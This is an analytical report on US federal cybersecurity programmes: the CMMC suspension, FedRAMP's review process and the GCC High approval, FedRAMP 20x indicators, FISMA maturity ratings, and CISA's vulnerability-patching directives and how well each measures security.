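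If all 2,000 certified contractors paid about what the department estimated for a small company, they spent roughly $200 million. Some of that may still pay off. The consultancy BDO, in *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, expects certification to keep setting companies apart, and assessors are still taking bookings. The certificates' value will depend heavily on whether the reformed programme recognises them, which the Cyber AB has asked the department to guarantee.

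The larger harm may come with the next deadline. The department has now stopped CMMC twice, in 2021 and 2026, each time before outside certification became a general requirement. A contractor that hears of a new date can reasonably guess that it will slip too. Until July, the best reason to get certified early was that a company that waited might not find an assessor in time. Now a company also has to weigh the chance that there will be no deadline. If enough companies wait, few will be ready when the date approaches, and that will become a reason to postpone again.

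The assessors also acted early, because the department had told them there would be work. Firms paid to secure their networks, and individuals paid for training. The Cyber AB warned that assessors would not survive another long break without some assurance about existing certificates and continued assessments. The department justified the pause partly by a shortage of assessors, but the pause could leave it with even fewer.

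A government need not keep a bad deadline just to look firm. If the department had gone ahead in November without enough assessors, it might have had to issue waivers in bulk, which would also have taught companies that the rule was negotiable. But it could easily have treated companies that had certified early better, by announcing on the day of the suspension that existing certificates would count under any new rules. Instead, Davies said that day that her office had not yet told the Cyber AB about the pause, and she and Duffey did not rule out cancelling CMMC altogether.

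### What might replace it

Several proposals are meant to keep some independent checking at a lower cost. PreVeil suggested that small companies assess themselves but submit evidence that others can audit, with real penalties for misleading claims, while larger companies continue to use outside assessors. This would shorten the queue for assessors, and evidence is harder to fabricate than a score. PreVeil would also benefit, because its software produces compliance documents. CSIS preferred federal loans or grants to help small companies pay for assessments, like those that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer.

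The department could also stage the controls themselves. The Cyber AB's short list of valuable controls overlaps with the requirements that contractors most often fail. An assessor could check a handful of these much faster than all 110, so the same number of assessors could visit many more companies. But some companies would probably neglect the controls that weren't on the short list.

The task force was due to finish its review in mid-September, and Davies promised to publish its report. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-running problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In early December 2026 the programme still appeared to be in Phase 1, with no new date for mandatory outside assessment.

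A substantial redesign would probably need new regulations, and the last set took from November 2021 to September 2025. The department has also not yet adopted the third revision of SP 800-171, which NIST published in May 2024. The bodies that train assessors say they could need up to a year after its adoption to update their courses and exams.

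## Approving cloud services: FedRAMP

An agency that rents email or storage from a cloud company puts its data on computers that it doesn't own and can't easily inspect. In December 2010 OMB told agencies to move to the cloud where feasible. Each agency then vetted services for itself, and sometimes read the same federal requirements differently from other agencies. OMB created FedRAMP in 2011 to end the duplicate vetting. The programme's slogan was "do once, use many times", meaning that every agency that wanted a service could rely on one thorough assessment of it.

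Like CMMC, FedRAMP is designed to make companies meet security requirements before they can sell to the government. It covers cloud services, and the requirements are stricter for services that handle more sensitive data. In practice, many agencies used services that FedRAMP had not approved. In one important case, so many agencies were already using a service that FedRAMP's reviewers felt unable to refuse it.

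### The traditional path

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs FedRAMP. Under the traditional path, which FedRAMP calls Rev5, a service goes through seven steps:

1. **Impact level.** The provider rates its service low, moderate or high, according to how much harm a breach or an outage could do. The rating determines which baseline of controls applies.
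2. **Sponsor.** The provider finds an agency that wants the service and is willing to take it through the process.
3. **Security plan.** The provider describes how it meets each control.
4. **Assessment.** The provider hires an accredited outside firm, which tests the service and reports what it found. The provider then writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses.
5. **Agency decision.** The sponsor reviews all this and, if it accepts the risk, issues an "authority to operate".
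6. **FedRAMP's review.** FedRAMP's own staff check the documents and list the service as authorised on a public marketplace.
7. **Monitoring.** Each month the provider sends in vulnerability scans and an updated list of unfixed weaknesses, and an assessor returns every year.

Any other agency can then rely on the same documents, though it still has to issue its own authority to operate.

A provider could also apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The board chose which services to review, partly based on demand, but it processed few of them. FedRAMP (2025) noted that a later pilot had 26 providers, more than all the services the board had processed in its last four years.

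### Slow, costly and reused

Agencies reused FedRAMP approvals. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), FedRAMP had authorised 300 services by April 2023, and the 24 largest agencies had used those authorisations 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019. That is about five agencies per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its cost of sponsoring a service at about $380,000. Five agencies each doing that work alone would spend about $1.9 million, so sharing one review could save a lot, even after each agency does a shorter check of its own.

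The trouble was getting services through the first review. In a September 2025 account of its history, FedRAMP (2025) said it had been "a program operating in crisis" a year earlier. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and only a little over 350 services had finished the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year.

Nobody knows what the process cost. GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers, and their estimates for a single service ran from $12,000 to $3.7 million:

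| Who paid | Estimate for one service | How they worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration | $18,000 | Average staff time |
| Department of Health and Human Services | $69,000 | Average staff time, for services sponsored at headquarters |
| Department of Homeland Security | $12,000 to $378,000 | Staff time for each service, including later annual assessments |
| Treasury | $205,000 to $706,000 | Project budgets, including the approval of its own systems that used the service |
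| One provider | $367,000 | The outside assessor's fee only |
| One small provider | $3 million | Assessor, staff, contractors and rebuilding its infrastructure |

As with CMMC, much of the spread in reported costs comes from what people chose to include. OMB had never told agencies which costs to track. GAO pointed out that without consistent figures, OMB could not tell whether any reform lowered costs, which was one of FedRAMP's purposes. In January 2026, FedRAMP asked for public comments on reporting assessment costs, according to its changelog (FedRAMP (2026)).

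### Agencies that didn't wait

OMB had made FedRAMP mandatory, and agencies had until June 2014 to make their existing services comply. In late 2022, nine large agencies, including GSA itself, told OMB that they were still using services FedRAMP had not authorised.

Nine agencies was probably an undercount, because the departments of the Treasury and Veterans Affairs, which were not among the nine, told GAO that they too had used unauthorised services. Some of these services met needs specific to one agency, and others were older than FedRAMP. GAO also blamed OMB for not checking that agencies complied. In 2019 GAO had recommended that OMB monitor compliance and hold agencies to account. Four years later OMB had designed a process for this but had not fully carried it out.

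Small providers had a harder time than agencies because they couldn't ignore the rule. Several companies told GAO they had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them, for example by changing how they encrypted data. Some had to run a second, government-only copy of their existing tools. Different assessors interpreted the requirements differently, and one provider found that its costs could rise significantly depending on the interpretation.

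Four providers, two of them small businesses, also said agencies wanted their service but didn't want to sponsor it. Agencies have a reason to wait, because the sponsor pays for the review, possibly several hundred thousand dollars, and other agencies can then get the same service for much less. A large company with existing federal customers can usually persuade one of them to sponsor it, but a start-up may have no federal customer to ask and may be unable to win one until its service is approved.

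GAO spoke to only 13 providers and cautioned that their views might not represent the rest. But providers and assessors had also complained about sponsorship in FedRAMP's own survey, calling it a "major pain point".

### The approval of GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. It took almost five years to get through FedRAMP's review. In 2026, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica published an account of the review based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

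The Justice Department sponsored GCC High, did its own evaluation, approved the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the documents that April, and its reviewers noticed that they lacked basic diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it on the way. Microsoft said these were too hard to draw for every service in the package, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of email alone. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details.

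John Bergin, Microsoft's representative in the talks, told ProPublica that there was no standard for such diagrams and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". The company said it had found other ways to share the information. Bergin's complaint has some merit, since a reviewer who keeps asking for more detail without saying how much is enough can delay any company. But FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and its reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Two people who had worked on such services said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code. If so, Microsoft may not have had the information the reviewers wanted.

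Microsoft had also paid two outside firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. According to a former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that getting enough information out of Microsoft for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". Kratos nonetheless recommended GCC High in its official report. Kratos stands by the report, "absolutely refutes" that it would sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings.

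The private warnings rest on one anonymous source, but FedRAMP did encourage assessors to pass on concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to raise them with the client who paid them. This gave the government useful information, but it also amounted to an admission that the official reports, which other agencies would rely on, might omit the worst problems. GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and that they should record problems as formal findings. FedRAMP sanctioned Kratos by putting it on a corrective action plan. The firm objected to the plan but gave some of its assessors more training.

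In the summer of 2023 the White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing on the theft of federal email from Microsoft, which the State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" alarm had caught. The hackers had broken into a service FedRAMP had already authorised, GCC, which is a cheaper counterpart to GCC High. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, came away believing that he had White House support for standing firm. In October he ended the GCC High review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. His staff had by then held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. That is 12 working weeks for one person, so most of the review's three and a half years must have been spent waiting.

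At a meeting that December the Justice Department took Microsoft's side. Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High there and was now the department's chief information officer, sat next to Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP accredits the assessors and should therefore accept what they conclude. That would be a good argument if someone other than Microsoft had chosen and paid them. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says this had nothing to do with her decisions on GCC High, and that she stands by her evaluation.)

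In mid-2024 a new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which looked at other evidence instead of the diagrams. The team finished reviewing two of the many services in the package and found "fundamental" problems in them, including with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

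The team explained in its summary that refusing would affect the agencies already using GCC High. In early 2020 a refusal would have affected mainly the Justice Department. But FedRAMP's rules let agencies deploy a service while it was under review, and the marketplace listed GCC High as "in process", which Microsoft could use as advertising. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards. Defence contractors, including Boeing, adopted it too, because the Defense Department required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. Every month without a decision made a refusal more disruptive, and Microsoft had little to lose by answering slowly.

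FedRAMP's decision to approve GCC High is defensible. Agencies would probably have kept using it anyway, so a refusal might only have added another unauthorised service to those in federal use, whereas approval gave FedRAMP conditions to enforce. The Justice Department also thought GCC High was safer than its old data centres, and ProPublica's account doesn't show that hackers got into it. But the reviewers had no way to know how safe it was. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," one of them told the Justice Department in 2023.

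Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the second team's criticisms and has met the conditions. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had since significantly reformed its governance. One of the unknowns surfaced in 2025, when Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain its government clouds. The written security plan for GCC High had not mentioned foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has stopped using them on government systems.

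### A new law and a redesign

Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which replaced the Joint Authorization Board with a new board and gave GSA a year to find a way to automate assessments. In January 2024, just after the deadline, GAO reported that FedRAMP was still buying the technology.

In July 2024, OMB replaced the original policy with memorandum M-24-15, which called for approving many more cloud services, creating new routes to approval and automating more of the process. It also called for "rigorous reviews" by expert staff able to test providers' claims about their security. Making reviews both faster and more rigorous usually takes more money or a better method, and FedRAMP soon had less money.

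FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, was supposed to be the better method. Under the traditional path, a provider writes an explanation of each control, and an assessor checks it once a year. Under 20x, the provider has to show that it achieves a list of security results called key security indicators, such as continually checking whether its machines are set up to limit network traffic. The provider decides how to do this and, where it can, writes software that queries its systems and produces the evidence in a standard machine-readable format. An assessor, still hired by the provider, examines the approach, ideally including the code behind the checks. The software keeps running after approval, so agencies can see whether a result has worsened since the last assessment. In the pilots, providers didn't need an agency sponsor.

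| Stage | Dates | Submissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, low impact | April to September 2025 | 26 | 12 initial approvals |
| Second pilot, moderate impact | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 | 8 initial approvals |
| Open to all providers | From August 2026 | Nearly 100 products in process by early November | 7 entry-level certifications and 1 at moderate level |

The pilot figures come from FedRAMP's *Timeline*, and FedRAMP later approved more of the pilot services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that submissions to the first pilot ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing", and that reviewers, who had not expected so many, finished only half of them on time. But dropping the sponsor requirement brought in companies that the old path had kept out, especially makers of compliance software.

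The rules for general use came out in June 2026 and replaced the three impact levels with four classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Class A is a new entry class for providers that plan to go higher, and that B, C and D correspond to low, moderate and high. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for everyone, including services approved under the old path, and FedRAMP will take no new applications for that path after 11 June 2027.

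In August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services. It added ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later, and prioritized services could enter the second pilot without having passed the first. In early November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification, which lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its product. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and about 13 other products held pilot certifications at that level, that Google's Gemini for Government held one at the level below, and that Anthropic had products in the certification process.

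Those roughly 14 Class C pilot certifications match the 14 submissions to the second pilot, so nearly every applicant seems to have passed. That isn't surprising, because the entrants were a select group and FedRAMP worked closely with them. But it means the pilots haven't shown that 20x can screen out a bad service.

None of the indicators is specific to AI. The same indicators for logins, backups and network traffic apply to ChatGPT and to a payroll system. A certification is therefore some evidence of how well the company guards its data, but not of whether the model gives reliable answers or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

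### What the indicators measure

After the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that its approach frees security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security". Its guidance, *Key Security Indicators*, says more precisely that controls only define protections, while the indicators provide "measurable validation that those protections are functioning properly". That would make the indicators outcome measures, or close to it.

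Most of them aren't. The full list, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has 46 indicators. Twenty-seven of them call for a review of something, and three mention testing. These five show the range:

| What the indicator asks for | What a pass would show |
|---|---|
| Keep testing the ability to recover from an incident | The control worked when someone tried it |
| Disable or secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity | The control works, if the evidence includes a real or simulated alert. Otherwise, a rule exists |
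| Encrypt information or otherwise secure it | A setting is on wherever the software looked |
| Keep reviewing whether machines limit network traffic | Someone, or some software, keeps checking a setting |
| Review and demonstrate executives' support for security | Managers back the security team, at least on the record |

Checking a setting continuously is still valuable. Under the old path, an engineer could switch off encryption on a server the day after the assessor left, and people outside the company might not find out for a year. Software that checked the setting every hour would catch the change. But a provider that had lost track of where its data travelled, as reviewers suspected of Microsoft, could report perfect encryption at every point it knew about while data elsewhere was unencrypted.

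FedRAMP also lets providers choose their own standards. It is "intentionally vague" about what a provider should do for each indicator, and in most cases it sets no numbers. This weakens even the recovery test, the best in the table, because a provider that gives itself a week to recover will pass more easily than one that aims for an hour. FedRAMP argues that services differ too much for one number to suit them all, and that providers will compete to show agencies better results. The first point is right, but the second depends on agencies having people with time to compare the results.

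In the second pilot, assessors liked working closely with providers but, in FedRAMP's words, "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". This matters a great deal when code produces the evidence, because somebody has to read the code and check which servers it skips. A provider paying for the assessment has no particular reason to want that done thoroughly.

One of FedRAMP's best tests is outside its list of indicators. In late 2025 the programme discovered that its messages about an emergency security directive had systematically failed to reach providers because nobody was monitoring the inboxes. It made answering those messages a condition of certification, and it now sends test messages every quarter to see who responds (FedRAMP (2026)). A provider can't pass by describing its inbox procedures or holding a meeting to review them. The test is narrow,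 but it takes almost no effort to run and the result is hard to fake. Few of the 46 indicators would be as simple to check from outside, but FedRAMP could test some of them in a similar way, for instance by asking a provider to restore a randomly chosen backup while a reviewer watches.

### More approvals from fewer people

In the year to September 2025, FedRAMP cleared its backlog and completed 144 authorisations, more than five times its earlier average. The new 20x process had produced only about a dozen approvals by then, so the old process must have accounted for nearly all the rest.

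FedRAMP did this even though the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had cut its staff and budget early on. ProPublica reports that it has about two dozen employees left and $10 million a year, its lowest budget in a decade. People who have worked for the programme told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. Some of the extra approvals may have been easy ones, such as applications that were nearly finished when the year began, and a process that once took two years surely had some waste in it. FedRAMP would need to have someone re-examine a sample of the 144 approvals to show that its reviewers had become quicker without becoming more lenient, and it doesn't appear to have published such a review.

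GSA has also changed how it describes the purpose of a review. M-24-15 called for FedRAMP to analyse and validate providers' claims. GSA now says the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. FedRAMP now grants a "certification", a term meant to prevent confusion with an agency's own authority to operate.

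This division of labour is reasonable, because an agency can accept more risk for a weather map than for court records. But agencies often lack the staff to do thorough reviews, which is why they wanted to share one in the first place. GAO has also found that some agencies had not fully implemented their own continuous monitoring of cloud systems. If FedRAMP only passes the information along and the agency assumes that FedRAMP has judged it, only the provider and the assessor it paid have done so. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write M-24-15, told ProPublica that the public "doesn't expect FedRAMP to say they're just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

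It has also become harder to see whether agencies are sharing reviews. In July 2026, FedRAMP removed reuse figures from its public marketplace. In November, it wrote that agencies were already using the pilot-certified services widely, but that it lacked the data to show this.

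## Agency maturity ratings and patching deadlines compared

Two other programmes have produced years of results on how well civilian agencies protect their own systems. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), inspectors general rate each agency's whole security programme once a year. A directive CISA issued in November 2021 required agencies to fix specific software flaws by set dates, usually within a few weeks.

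The maturity ratings are broad, and it is still hard to tell whether a highly rated agency is harder to break into. The patching directive covered a much smaller task, and there is fairly good evidence that it made agencies patch faster.

### How an agency gets its rating

An agency's inspector general scores it from Level 1 (ad hoc) to Level 5 (optimized) on five functions: identifying its systems and risks, protecting them, detecting attacks, responding to them, and recovering afterwards. The inspector general then rates the whole programme effective or not effective. OMB normally expects Level 4 for an effective rating, because an agency at Level 3 follows its rules without measuring whether they work. For example, an office that trains every employee to spot phishing might be at Level 3. To reach Level 4, it could send fake phishing emails, count how many people click, and change the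 training if too many do.

Inspectors general can depart from this threshold if they think an agency's mission, resources or challenges justify it. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) lists the scores and verdicts for 23 large civilian agencies, including these:

| Agency | Fiscal year | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
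| Department of Education | 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not effective |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Treasury | 2022 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2022 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| State Department | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |
| General Services Administration | 2022 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Effective |

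In 2021 the Department of Education and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received identical scores, but their inspectors general reached opposite verdicts. A year later the Treasury scored at least as high as the EPA on every function, but only the EPA passed. Each inspector general may have had good reasons, but a reader comparing the verdicts can't see them. GAO recommended a more precise scale in 2022. OMB declined, and its director argued that the existing scale leaves room for context.

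Inspectors general rated 18 of the 23 agencies not effective in fiscal 2021 and 15 in fiscal 2022, the latest year in GAO's report. GAO left out the Defense Department because its results are classified. No more than eight agencies were rated effective in any year from 2017 to 2022. Some of the improvement in 2022 may have come from OMB telling inspectors general to assess only a core set of metrics that year.

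### Complaints about the metrics

Twelve of 24 chief information officers' offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general told GAO that the FISMA metrics did not always accurately evaluate an agency's security programme. Fifteen of the chief information officers' offices wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance. Officials from several inspectors general's offices agreed that the reviews should reflect how an agency handles real security problems rather than its ability to write policies.

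Chief information officers also send OMB their own answers to hundreds of data requests, many of which have no target. One office gave GAO an example of how these figures can mislead. In it, nine of an agency's ten systems are single servers that encrypt their stored data, while the tenth has 100,000 devices holding unencrypted sensitive data. The agency can truthfully report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, although only nine of its 100,009 machines do.

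An agency can also get better at being evaluated. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which had the highest scores in 2022, told GAO that their leaders care about reaching Level 5. Staff prepare with checklists based partly on the metrics, and give the inspector general their own proposed ratings with supporting documents. This may well improve security, since people often fix problems before an inspection. But GSA was one of the nine large agencies that told OMB in late 2022 they were using cloud services FedRAMP had not authorised.

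OMB replied that it couldn't measure progress if it changed the metrics substantially every year, and that separate metrics for large and small agencies would make results harder to compare. Both points are reasonable, and the 2022 change shows why the first matters.

The ratings also cover problems that no scan would find. For example, someone usually has to ask people at the agency to discover that nobody is responsible for a system. Twenty-one of 24 inspectors general said that weak management accountability had contributed to ineffective programmes.

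### Do higher ratings mean fewer incidents?

Agencies reported fewer incidents in years when more of them had effective programmes, based on the three most recent years with figures for both. The 2020 count comes from GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022).

| Fiscal year | Agencies with effective programmes, out of 23 | Incidents reported by civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
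| 2020 | 7 | 30,819 |
| 2021 | 5 | 32,543 |
| 2022 | 8 | 30,659 |

Three years are too few to establish a pattern, and the total number of incidents is a poor measure of security because a lost laptop counts as much as a spy reading an ambassador's email. In 2022 the largest category was "other/unknown", followed by improper use by authorized users. The total could have fallen by 6% that year without any change in the number of successful break-ins.

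Agencies can also report only the incidents they detect. An agency that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents at first. One that misses most intrusions will have a misleadingly low count. Detection was the lowest-rated function across the agencies in 2022, so many incidents may be missing from the total.

Counting only serious incidents avoids some of these problems, but few occur. Agencies reported three major incidents in fiscal 2022. The Department of Agriculture exposed personal details of 69,708 people, the Internal Revenue Service (part of the Treasury) had a breach of data from tax-exempt organisations' forms, and the Department of Education had a breach through a contractor's loan website. Education had just received its first effective rating in at least two years. So one of the eight agencies rated effective had a major incident, as did two of the 15 others,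 or about 13% of each group. One more breach would have changed the comparison substantially.

The comparison also leaves out what attackers want. The National Science Foundation passed in both years, but it holds far less that a criminal could use than the Internal Revenue Service does.

A department-wide score can also hide one very good team. The State Department's inspector general gave the department a 2 for detection in fiscal 2022, the year before its staff caught the theft of email from Microsoft's cloud.

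A better test would send the same attack team against similar agencies with different ratings. In 2022, though, agencies had used attack teams on only 318 of their 6,218 systems.

### A list of flaws that attackers use

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive issued in November 2021, required civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to have used.

Until then, agencies had mostly set priorities by severity. A 2019 directive gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. But a severity score measures how much damage an attack could do, and attackers never use most severe flaws. CISA estimated that they had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. These included some low-scoring flaws, which attackers use because they can get in through one minor flaw and then use another to gain more control.

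CISA therefore started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA lists a flaw only if the flaw has an identification number from the public register of flaws, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. In July 2022 the catalogue had 787 entries, compared with 56,342 flaws that scored high or critical, according to CISA's slides *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022).

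Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that in practice CISA moved to three weeks for most flaws in early 2022. CISA didn't grant waivers. An agency that couldn't patch a machine in time had to remove or isolate it.

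CISA expected agencies to report automatically through the same monitoring dashboards that GAO later surveyed. From October 2022, agencies that hadn't connected to them had to send an update every two weeks. The directive carried no penalty for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

This design avoids one weakness of condition triggers. Agencies can't delay the deadline by failing to look for flaws, because CISA sets it for every agency when it lists a flaw. But they can still overlook a listed flaw on a machine missing from their inventory.

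### Did agencies patch faster?

Edwards works for Bitsight, a company that scans the internet from outside and sells security ratings. In 2023 its scanners covered about 1.4 million organisations and could recognise 195 of the listed flaws. CISA published its own results in Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*. The main comparisons are:

| Comparison | Source | Result |
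|---|---|---|
| Listed and unlisted flaws, at all organisations | Edwards | Half fixed within 174 days, against 621 days |
| Agencies and all other organisations, for critical flaws with a one-week deadline | Edwards | 53.6% fixed on time, against 34.2% |
| Change in the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more | Goldstein and colleagues | Down 72% at agencies, and down 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators |

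The gap between 174 and 621 days is weak evidence that the directive sped up patching. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in Bitsight's sample were critical, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organisations fix critical flaws sooner anyway. They fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, but fixed listed and unlisted medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed. An attack also brings news coverage and warnings from the software's maker, so some of the remaining gap would exist without CISA's list. And the directive didn't bind most of the organisations in the sample.

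Comparing agencies with other organisations is more useful, because both groups faced the same flaws and Edwards measured them against the same dates. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. But agencies may already have been faster before 2021, because they tend to be large, and in Bitsight's data larger organisations generally fix listed flaws sooner.

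The CISA figures help with this problem because they show change over time. Agencies improved much more than the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service, which also received warnings but had no duty to act on them. However, CISA was assessing its own programme and didn't publish the starting levels. If agencies began with a larger backlog of old, easily fixed flaws, their share could have fallen further for that reason alone.

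These comparisons have different weaknesses but give the same result, so the directive probably made agencies patch faster, though nobody can say by how much. Agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws they were supposed to fix within a week.

Edwards may have overstated the number of missed deadlines. Bitsight's scanners began looking for one flaw in Microsoft's email server only in September 2023, when the only machines left to find were those that owners had left unpatched for years, so the data contain no on-time fixes for that flaw.

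Goldstein and colleagues also reported that agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in about two years. That took a lot of work, but the total is hard to turn into a measure of safety, since updating one program on 10,000 laptops presumably counts as 10,000 fixes. Goldstein gave Congress a more useful figure. According to The Record's *CISA: Agencies seeing steep decrease in known exploited vulnerabilities on federal networks*, he testified that agencies' exposure to attack through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, even though the list had grown.

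### Three days instead of three weeks

Even in 2021, a two-week deadline was often too late. CISA estimated that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day they became public, and half within two days. AI is now helping attackers find and exploit flaws faster. CISA's *BOD 26-04* gives this as a reason for replacing the 2019 and 2021 directives in June 2026.

Organisations in general had also become slower to fix flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA officials cited Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

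The new directive sets deadlines using four questions:

1. Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list?
3. Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, weekends included. Other flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next system upgrade, as 陳 (2026) reported in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* for the Taiwanese outlet iThome. When the answers to all four questions point to high risk, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in. This is an improvement, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was applied.

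CISA answers three of the questions for every flaw, and the agency answers only the one about exposure. An agency could give itself more time by classifying a public server as internal. But an outsider can check this answer more easily than the others, by trying to connect to the server.

The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026) requires the cloud services it oversees to follow matching rules from the same day. CISA already sets very short deadlines for some flaws. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on a Tuesday in October, describes an order covering PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

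People familiar with the programme disagree about whether agencies can meet the deadlines. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline despite recent staff cuts, and that CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline for this reason. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

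Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often, and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Butera's 1% is compatible with Beardsley's prediction, because more than 25,000 new flaws became public in 2022, and 1% of those would be about 250, or about one every working day.

### Why repair times are easier to measure

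Time to repair comes close to measuring an outcome, because it is the length of time an attacker could have used a known flaw. It also requires little judgement. Two people who scan the same server will usually agree on whether the flaw is still there, whereas two inspectors general gave opposite verdicts to agencies with identical scores.

Outsiders can also measure internet-facing systems. Bitsight didn't need the agencies' permission or documents, so no agency could improve its result by preparing better evidence. The easiest way to game this measure is often to improve security. For example, an agency could take a vulnerable server off the internet before the scan, but that would also protect the server from most attackers.

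The short deadlines help too. CISA added about 17 flaws a month in 2023, and whether agencies had patched each one could be checked a few weeks later. An inspector general produces one rating a year, and OMB may change the metrics between ratings.

Companies and local governments run much of the same software as federal agencies but didn't have to obey the directive, so researchers can compare the two groups. They can't do this for FISMA ratings, because every federal agency must be rated and no other organisations are.

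These advantages mostly apply to machines that are visible from outside an agency's network. CISA's external scans can't find flaws that are visible only from inside, so for those flaws CISA has to rely on the agency's own monitoring tools and inventory.

### What the list can't cover

CISA lists a flaw only after someone has tried to exploit it, so the directive can't protect the first victims. On 27 May 2023, Russian-linked hackers used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to attack the Department of Energy. The program's maker didn't announce the flaw until four days later, so an agency with a perfect patching record would have been just as exposed.

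Agencies also can't patch everything they depend on. Only Microsoft could fix the weakness in its cloud that let hackers read State Department email. And many security problems aren't software flaws. An agency could fix every listed flaw on time and still have a help desk that resets passwords for strangers, or a network that can be opened entirely with one stolen password. FISMA evaluations do cover such problems, though imprecisely.

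It is also unclear how many break-ins faster patching has prevented. Fixing a flaw that attackers are using almost certainly prevents some attacks, but the attackers may look for another flaw. The most direct test of the programme would be how often intruders still get into agencies through listed flaws, but CISA doesn't appear to have published those figures.

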